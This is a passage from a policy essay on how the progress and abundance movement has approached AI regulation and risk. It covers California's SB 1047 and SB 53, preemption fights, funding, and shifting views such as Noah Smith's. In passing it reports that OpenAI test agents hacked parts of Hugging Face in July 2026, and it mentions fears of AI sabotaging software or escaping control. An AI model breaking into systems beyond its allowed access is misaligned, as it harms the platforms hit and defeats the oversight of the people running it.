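NEPA is also an awkward precedent for the movement because it is a disclosure rule, and many in the movement would prefer disclosure rules for AI. NEPA became a barrier because builders have to wait for the environmental study and courts can halt the work. A law that makes AI companies publish their safety plans but lets them carry on without approval lacks both features, though legislators could add them later.

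### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Wiener wanted to prevent AI from helping people attack infrastructure or make weapons of mass destruction, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

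Dean Ball, then a little-known researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, attacked the bill in an email that Cowen published that April as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (Ball 2024). Ball complained that the bill mentioned models that commit crimes autonomously or "escape" from data centres, which he called "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He objected most to requiring developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had risked jail whenever a criminal used one of their computers.

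Two of the movement's policy groups also criticized California's AI bill, SB 1047. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, is separate from the abundance movement of Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Neil Chilson and a colleague from the institute signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), as did Adam Thierer, the advocate of permissionless innovation. The signatories argued that the bill would write the precautionary principle into law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, objected to a "chillingly vague enforcement regime" in a statement that Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes.

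Some of this was exaggerated. A developer who couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities could still have trained the model by following the bill's safety rules, and perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not have sent anybody to prison. The letter's complaint about the $100 million threshold was stronger. If computing costs fell by 30 percent a year, a model that cost $120 million to train would, a year later, cost $84 million, and a competitor could build an equally dangerous one without any of the bill's duties.

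The hardest objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer who has published a model can't shut down other people's copies or control how they retrain it, so the bill might have ended open publication of frontier models. Wiener's supporters could reply that this lack of control was what worried them, and point to Kevin Esvelt's work on retraining open models.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty and a proposed new regulatory division in August. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, mainly because it regulated how models were developed instead of harmful uses of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

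Ball welcomed the veto the next day in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He thought the bill had tried to do too much at once. It would even have made data centres check their customers' identities, a requirement hardly anyone had discussed. But he feared that California would regulate uses of AI instead, and that businesses would have to file paperwork whenever they tried something new with a computer.

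Ball also appealed to the losing side. During the campaign, the bill's supporters had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. After the veto, Rob Wiblin wondered whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" with unions and campaigners against disinformation. Ball hoped they wouldn't, because he regarded the AI safety movement as pro-science, "anti-stagnation" and a long-term ally of anyone who wanted technology to transform the world for the better. He suggested that the two sides take up audits, whistleblower protection and transparency one at a time.

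### What became law

Legislators did roughly that. Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a pared-down successor. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require official approval of models. In a statement from the Governor of California (2025), three of the experts endorsed the law as a step towards "trust but verify".

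Newsom signed the frontier AI bill exactly a year after the veto. Some of the biggest companies had spent millions of dollars on a last-minute campaign against it, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Others, including Anthropic, had publicly supported it.

Illinois added audits in July 2026 with SB 315, which combines disclosure with checks by private auditors. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Another law firm, Akerman, thinks SB 315 may become the national standard by default if Congress passes nothing.

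These laws are much closer to Crawford's list than SB 1047 was. They turn scaling policies into public commitments, and private auditors do a job like that of Underwriters Laboratories. Crawford had already made that comparison for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The laws' weakness is that each company largely writes its own plan. California can punish a company for breaking its promises, but the company can limit that risk by promising little. Incident reports help people learn from failures, but anyone who accepts Premise 4 will doubt that there will be time to learn from the worst failure.

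### Two wish lists for Washington

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan and received about 10,000 comments. Two of them show how differently progress groups think about AI.

The Institute for Progress (2025) argued that no AI company spends enough to keep Chinese government hackers out, because one that did would fall behind rivals that didn't. It proposed that government create "Special Compute Zones", where developers could quickly get permits for data centres of at least five gigawatts, each using as much electricity as several nuclear plants produce. In return, developers would have to meet strict security standards. The institute also wanted a government team to test models for national security risks, and a research programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to find out how AI models work inside.

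Chilson and Smith, writing for the Abundance Institute, agreed about permits and electricity but little else. They regarded AI models as general-purpose software that poses "no inherent consumer risks" until someone applies it to a purpose. They therefore wanted to regulate only how models are used, and to limit developers' liability for what other people do with them. They asked the administration to rename the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute and keep it out of controversial policy. They also proposed a legal "right to compute", under which government could restrict private computing only for a compelling and demonstrated reason.

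Their view of models is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the agents, so a rule that covered only outside businesses using them would not have applied.

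The two comments also differ on chips. The Institute for Progress wanted tighter export controls and better enforcement, helped by research on security features that would let officials track chips. The Abundance Institute's AI proposals cover state laws, White House oversight of regulators, government data and liability, but not chip exports. Export controls restrict foreign buyers, so a person could support them and still support a right to compute for Americans. But an export control is a kind of chip licence, and officials who could track chips abroad could use the same hardware to enforce the domestic licences that Crawford opposes.

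Ezra Klein has been more willing than any of these groups to consider slowing AI down. In a *New York Times* column in March 2023, he argued that people must either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow it, and that even doing both might not be enough. A month later he called for audits, better security and some legal liability for developers, which the Abundance Institute wants to limit. *Abundance*, his 2025 book with Thompson, is mostly about housing, energy and science, but it opens with an imagined 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week and people share the profits.

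The Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, included items from both wish lists. It called for research on how models work, government testing for security risks and stronger enforcement of chip controls. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. The plan was not binding by itself, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that three executive orders issued alongside it did bind federal agencies. One order sped up permits for data centres.

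### Who gets to make the rules

Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills under consideration in state legislatures by late February 2025. Senator Ted Cruz tried to use that summer's budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) interprets the vote as a clear rejection of the idea. The Center for American Progress (2025), which also opposed the provision, attributes the vote to flawed drafting and Senate procedure. Supporters soon tried again, so they evidently took the second view.

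Ball offered a smaller bargain that October in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published. For three years, it would have barred new state laws on only four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. In exchange, federal law would permanently require companies that spend heavily on AI research to explain how they test for and reduce severe risks. It would also require companies with widely used chatbots to publish how they want those chatbots to behave, including with children. Courts could still make companies pay for harm under ordinary law.

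The separate thresholds are clever because they account for companies like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. It has no chatbot to describe, but it spends enough on research to owe the public an account of the risks. The bargain would also have had a downside for safety, because it would probably have blocked the disclosure rules that Illinois passed nine months later.

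President Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some federal broadband money. Chilson and Smith had suggested both kinds of pressure in March. By spring 2026, Trump was also embracing some regulation, on subjects such as child safety and electricity prices, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

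Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed the debate more. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that the model's hacking abilities alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good unless the ban on state laws was narrowed.

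The year before, Ball had cited Bullock's point that Congress should override states when people broadly agree on the right rules. He admitted that people didn't agree about AI, but he wanted Congress to override the states anyway, to gain time to think. This argument is weaker when capabilities change as much in three years as they did between GPT-4 and Mythos. By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

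### From Mercatus to OpenAI

Ball has been involved with most of the institutions discussed here. He began at Mercatus, where Cowen is faculty director, in a project on AI and progress, and won a place on the Roots of Progress fellowship for bloggers, which several hundred people apply for each year. He then joined the White House science office. In *Biography*, he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of the Action Plan. After leaving government he became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and he also advised METR.

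In July 2026 Dean Ball joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, announced that he would remain a non-resident fellow at the foundation they run. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) called him a vocal critic of the industry and the government. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, put the appointment in the context of OpenAI's coming stock market listing. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) presented his career as an example of industry influence.

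In his first post for the team's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), published on 20 August, he argues that the largest long-term risk from AI is concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to run the government, and workers to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and governments can collect their revenue from data centres, rulers may no longer need anyone's consent. People could lose their power even if they kept voting. Ball, who belongs to a movement built on growth, writes that no amount of growth or scientific discovery would be worth that loss.

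He proposes a balance of power, an idea he takes from America's founders. He rejects extreme decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be out of balance. He wants individuals to have broad access to AI, often anonymously, and wants somebody to be accountable for any AI system that endangers bystanders. For a "small but serious" set of risks, he accepts collective action, but wants it to be as narrow as possible.

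He also accepts that some danger doesn't start with malicious people, citing the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks people are right to worry about superintelligence "untethered" from human control, though in 2024 he had described a law aimed at roughly that risk as science fiction. New evidence has changed his view of the risk, but he still prefers disclosure and liability to approval by officials.

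The post borrows James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers", meaning written promises, can't restrain power by themselves. The warning also applies to AI companies, because a safety framework that a company writes for itself is a written promise. Ball now works for OpenAI, one of the companies that would hold the power he worries about, though the post carries a notice that it doesn't speak for OpenAI.

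At Harvard in October, Ball attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He pointed out that unemployment was much lower than believers would once have predicted from AI's present abilities, but admitted that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, society might have to abandon much of liberalism. The Harvard Crimson also reported his forecast that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis". If he is right, people who fear overregulation have a good reason to support modest laws early, because panicked legislators are more likely to create the kind of agency Crawford warned about.

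### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a Twitter thread that drew 173 million views. Weeks of coverage of AI risk followed, and the heads of several leading companies endorsed finding ways to pace development. A wave of attacks on AI safety advocates began almost at once. The White House reposted a call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

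For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston found that many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm a16z, or to political groups such as Leading the Future and Alliance for the Future. He also found heavy posters with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss talk of danger as corporate hype.

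Johnston is himself an advocate who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' safety failings. He searched for people making these attacks, so his results can't show how common industry ties are among everyone who doubts AI risk. The timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because such a widely seen thread would have provoked critics all at once anyway. But the analysis supports the narrower claim that people with a financial or political stake did much to spread the attacks.

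Critics of the safety side accuse it of the same thing. In 2024 From the New World, the newsletter of Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, called a co-sponsor of SB 1047 "SBF-funded", a reference to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency founder. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced most of the money he meant to effective altruists, but noted that some of their money pays for technical research rather than campaigns.

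The complaint has some basis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. The Miami Herald reported that Humans First, a conservative group opposed to AI, grew out of the Center for AI Safety, the co-sponsor that Chau had attacked. Ball had warned against such alliances in 2024. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates made the opposite mistake, working quietly for so long that they left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populists.

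Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The progress institutes write proposals and don't run election campaigns on this scale. Johnston doesn't list the three institutes discussed here among the main promoters of the backlash.

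Their ideas can still overlap with the industry's. a16z thinks states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and Chilson and Smith cite the firm in their case against state laws. Thierer and other libertarians held similar views long before there was an AI industry, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone paid for their opinions. The Institute for Progress is easier to distinguish from a lobby because it asks for things that cost companies money, including strict security rules and limits on chip sales. By Sacks's reasoning, its funding from Coefficient Giving would make it part of the effective altruists' campaign against AI, although it spends much of its time trying to get data centres built faster.

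## What members of the movement believe, and who has changed position

Cowen, Crawford and the policy institutes often publish their opinions on AI, but most people in the progress movement don't. Nobody seems to have published a survey of their views, so there is no reliable figure for how many of them fear extinction or what their typical p(doom) is. The nearest thing is the feedback that the Roots of Progress Institute (2025) collected after its second annual conference, but the published results don't cover guests' views on AI.

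The remaining evidence is indirect. It includes what the organisers put on the programme, what guests noticed, whom the institute trains and who funds these activities.

### Three conferences at Lighthaven

The institute held its first conference in 2024. More than 350 people came to the second in October 2025, and the institute planned for about 400 at the third, on 8–11 October 2026. All three took place at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley run by effective altruists and rationalists. Anyone can apply to attend, but guests need an invitation, so even a perfect survey of them would describe people the organisers had chosen.

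Scott Alexander attended the Progress Conference in 2024. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2025* reprints a passage in which he wrote that most of the attendees he talked to were worried about safety and understood how AI might rapidly improve itself, though one might expect them to be "natural accelerationists". Most supported AI anyway, "out of some generic loyalty to Progress". He joked that they had noticed AI could threaten humanity within ten years and hoped, with hard work, to bring that down to five. He warned that he might have chosen a biased sample. As a famous writer on AI risk, he also tends to attract people who want to talk about it.

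Guests in 2025 described a more optimistic crowd. Corin Wagen, who runs a scientific software company, was surprised by how optimistic the median guest was about AI for science. Andrew Burleson had expected a Bay Area crowd anxious about "perceived existential threats" and instead found what he called "Pragmatic Optimism". Opinion may not have changed between the two years, though, because the people Alexander described both expected AI to speed up science and feared that it would kill everyone.

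The fullest account is *Inside the Minds Building the Future* (Rao, 2025), by a guest who talked to about 80 people. Rao reported that nearly everyone working in AI expected it to match top human experts within two to ten years, but that superintelligence was more controversial. A few guests discussed "positive alignment", which aims to make AI actively promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Rao works on this himself, which may be why he heard about it. He did not pick people at random or ask each of them for a p(doom), so his account can't be used to estimate how many guests were above a given level. His notes list themes, most of them on other subjects, including energy, longer lives, schools and ambition.

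The programmes give a better idea of what the organisers think. In 2025 the AI sessions were titled "AI Protopia" and covered faster science, free speech and government inertia. Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the speakers included five people from the Institute for Progress and two from Andreessen's firm. AI safety was more prominent the next year, when the Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026* announced a "Security & Resilience" track that included it alongside pandemic preparedness, biosecurity and supply chains. The organisers described the track in terms close to Crawford's argument for many partial layers of protection.

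The speakers announced for 2026 included Kevin Esvelt and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. Wiener is well known for his housing bills too, so the invitation doesn't mean that the movement had accepted his views on AI. No guest appears to have published an account of the safety sessions by early December. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a different event held around the same time, a Berkeley gathering of AI researchers, company executives, safety activists and politicians, and reports "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath its sunny surface. But many of the guests at The Curve work on AI for a living, so their mood is a poor guide to that of housing campaigners and metascience researchers.

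The list of the institute's writing fellows is even weaker evidence of what members believe about AI risk. Dean Ball was a fellow, but others named in the conference listings include Ruxandra Teslo, who works at a genomics institute, Ryan Puzycki, who writes about cities, and Andrew Miller, who writes about transport. Counting the fellows who write about AI would measure their interest in the subject rather than their views on its risks, since a fellow who never mentions AI might still be very afraid of it.

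### Money from effective altruists

The funding is much better documented. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, which has roots in EA and is now called Coefficient Giving, launched a fund to speed up growth and lower the cost of living. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, promised to spend at least $120 million over three years. Half came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors matched it, including Patrick Collison, one of the founders of progress studies, who gave an undisclosed amount.

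Open Philanthropy had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015 and more than $20 million to innovation policy since 2021. It was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress and supported Crawford's organisation in its early days. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for Progress* records three grants to the think tank in 2023, totalling $9,341,660 over three years.

These are large sums for a small movement, but the donors didn't publicly ask for work on AI risk in return. The announcement discusses housing, energy, clinical trials and science funding, but doesn't mention AI. Open Philanthropy listed the new fund under global health and well-being, and its work on AI under global catastrophic risks. Berger and Reid praise their housing grantees for results such as a zoning reform that New York officials expect to add 80,000 homes over fifteen years. Spending so much of the money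 on parking rules suggests that it wasn't meant to spread fear of AI.

Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, now oversees both Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy and its Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Coefficient Giving. The think tank's main known funder therefore employs one of its founders, which gives the think tank more reason than before to stay on good terms with people who worry about AI. But safety was part of its mission from its launch in 2022, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had been supporting it since October 2021, so there is no earlier period without the funding to compare with.

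AI companies hire from the same small group. Santi Ruiz spoke at the 2025 conference as a member of the Institute for Progress, and the 2026 programme listed him at Anthropic. Ball moved to OpenAI in the same year.

### Noah Smith raises his estimate

Noah Smith, an economics blogger close to the movement who wrote about its 2024 conference, has changed his mind most clearly. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he argued that language models wouldn't destroy humanity because all they could do was talk. They would have to persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach terrorists to make weapons.

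Smith (2026) took a very different tone on 13 February in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*. After his pet rabbit accidentally bit him, he realised that a tiger's bite would have killed him. He concluded that people would spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger".

Readers asked Smith what had changed, and a few days later he answered in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He admitted that he had partly been in a bad mood because the rabbit had been ill. He had always expected something more intelligent to succeed humanity, and had just described it more gloomily than usual. But he was also more afraid of a catastrophe that would kill people, because in 2023 he had overlooked that computer code is a language too. AI can learn it easily because a machine can check whether the code works, and an AI that can write and run programs by itself can do far more than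 talk.

One of Smith's new fears is starvation. Farm machinery runs on software, and he expects AI to write nearly all of it soon. If that software failed or an AI sabotaged it, there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. He cites an Anthropic trial in which developers who used AI scored 17 percent lower than those who coded by hand on a quiz about the work they had just done. He doesn't rank this danger first, because several companies make powerful AI and people could probably use one system to fix the damage done by another.

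Smith's worst fear is an engineered virus. He imagines a terrorist who removes the safeguards from an AI, has it design a hundred deadly viruses, and uses it to hack automated laboratories that can make them. He points to a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which virologists with doctorates scored 22.1 percent in their own specialities and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 percent. A terrorist would need more than good advice, though, and Smith says he is no expert on biology.

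Smith gave figures for these risks in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates. Shapira's title, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, is easy to misread because Smith's new figure of about 10 percent covers both extinction and the collapse of civilisation. He had previously put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and would have put the chance of collapse at perhaps 1 percent. He expects a collapse to leave survivors but doesn't know whether they could rebuild. When Shapira suggested a 5 percent chance of permanent ruin, Smith said he couldn't give a useful number. His estimate of the chance of disaster has therefore risen about tenfold, but it isn't known how much his estimate of existential risk has risen.

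The way he arrived at 10 percent doesn't inspire much confidence either. He asked several AI models for an estimate, got about 1.5 percent, and "badgered" them with further arguments until they reached 10. Opposing arguments might have brought the same models below 1 percent. He also noticed that the forecasts in a 2023 study clustered around zero and 10 percent.

Smith still doubts that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because he sees little reason for it to want to. He expects AI to develop from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god, and he fears the genie most because it does whatever its owner wishes. He therefore accepts Premise 1 but is mostly unpersuaded by Premises 2 and 3. His worry is closer to Michael Nielsen's about obedient AI than to Yudkowsky's about disobedient AI. However, the disaster he considers second most likely is an AI misunderstanding an instruction.

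According to Smith, Charles Jones has changed his mind in a similar way. Jones used to expect AI's greatest benefits and worst dangers to arrive together, but now expects the dangers to come first. That would make the gamble in his models less attractive, since some people would die before the benefits came.

Smith also told Shapira that he feels safer when an AI agent disobeys its user, because an agent that ignores orders might refuse to help a terrorist, and because a small disaster would warn society before a large one. Someone who fears loss of control would draw the opposite lesson, so the break-ins of July 2026 could have reassured Smith while alarming others. He was still engaged with AI risk in September, when he urged safety advocates to frighten the Chinese government.

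### The same agents, seen by Crawford

Jason Crawford began using coding agents at about the same time, and was delighted. In early 2025 he had to direct an AI closely to get a script that charted his workouts. A year later he was supervising three or four agents at once and struggling to keep them busy. In a March 2026 essay on The Roots of Progress, he wrote that it was "now impossible not to see" that this would change the world. He predicted that within a year or so teams of agents could do the work of a software firm, and he expected similar services in law, accounting and consulting to cost hundreds of dollars instead of tens of thousands.

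Crawford had become more impressed by what AI could do, which is relevant to Premise 1, but his main argument about safety had hardly changed since 2023. The essay doesn't discuss extinction or the sudden takeoff he had once doubted. He presents the agents as confirming his earlier prediction that people would move up into management.

But in June 2026 he explained on the same blog why he doesn't let AI draft his essays. He had written a paragraph on immigration, full of figures about visas and company founders, then asked ChatGPT for its own version after a long conversation about the same facts. He found the result bland and abstract, and thought no current AI had a real point of view.

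Smith and Crawford saw much the same AI coding agents within a few months of each other, so the evidence alone can't explain why their views differ. Smith asked what a malicious person could do with the agents, while Crawford, a former engineering manager, wrote about how to make them test their code.

### Others who moved, and some who didn't

Ball came to take loss of control more seriously in 2026, while Cowen and Pinker have hardly changed their views on extinction risk. Two bloggers outside the movement's institutions changed their minds for reasons that its members might recognise. Borretti (2026), in *The Education of a Doomer*, describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern. He started out believing, as many progress writers do, that automation is good because machines took over 99 percent of the work people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. Constantin, in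 *Rethinking AI*, had assumed that unconventional AI research would be "career suicide" and that nobody would pay for it. She changed her mind when she saw that companies would pay for it, which is evidence about the industry rather than about any particular model.

Clear cases of people becoming less worried are harder to find. Cowen was never very worried, and Bostrom's recent argument for speed doesn't depend on AI being safer than he used to think. Such changes are probably underreported, though. Shapira treated Smith's new estimate as "breaking news", but a writer who feels slightly calmer than last year has little reason to announce it.

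### Evidence, friends or money

If new evidence about AI explains a change of position, the person should be able to name the evidence, and the change should follow soon afterwards. Smith's change meets both conditions. Agents became much better at writing software in late 2025, and he raised his estimate within a few months. The explanation would be stronger if people with no connection to AI safety reacted in the same way. Smith also gave reasons other than new evidence. He told Shapira that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had led him to concentrate on superintelligence, and that he had neglected more likely disasters. He had already included engineered weapons in a list of dangers in 2023, so some of the change came from thinking harder about a danger he already knew about.

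Friendship could also explain it, since the same people keep meeting. *Bending the Curve* describes an earlier Curve conference at Lighthaven where accelerationists and people worried about AI "mostly get along". Afra Wang, a Roots of Progress fellow, has also attended The Curve, and Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* describes her looking across the table at President Biden's former AI adviser. To show that such meetings change minds, someone would need to find that attendees become more worried than similar people who stay away.

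Contact alone clearly isn't enough to change someone's position. At a Christmas party, people who work on AI safety drew Smith into a long conversation and, to his astonishment, found his ideas interesting. He then wrote *My thoughts on AI safety* to explain why he was "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Crawford has argued with effective altruists since at least 2020 and still opposes licences for AI. But friends also pass on arguments and news, so a person who learns about a dangerous new model from a friend has been influenced by both the friend and the news.

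Money would best explain the changes of position if people's opinions moved towards those of a new funder or employer soon after the first payment. EA grants should then make people more worried about AI, and jobs at AI companies should make them less worried. Ball doesn't fit this neatly. After joining OpenAI, he wrote about superintelligence escaping human control, though his preference for light regulation suits the company. Crawford's organisation received early support from Open Philanthropy, and he continued to criticise EA. Nothing in Smith's account points to a grant or a job, but he does earn money from readers. His blog has 441,000 subscribers, and he put the tiger post behind a paywall.

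Funding and belief could match closely even if funding changed nobody's mind, because donors look for people who already agree with them. A fairer test would compare the beliefs of applicants who won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed it. For the movement as a whole, someone could survey the same members every year about their p(doom), their employer, their funders and how many AI safety researchers they know. The Roots of Progress Institute could start by adding a few of these questions to the questionnaire it already sends its conference guests about their interests and goals.
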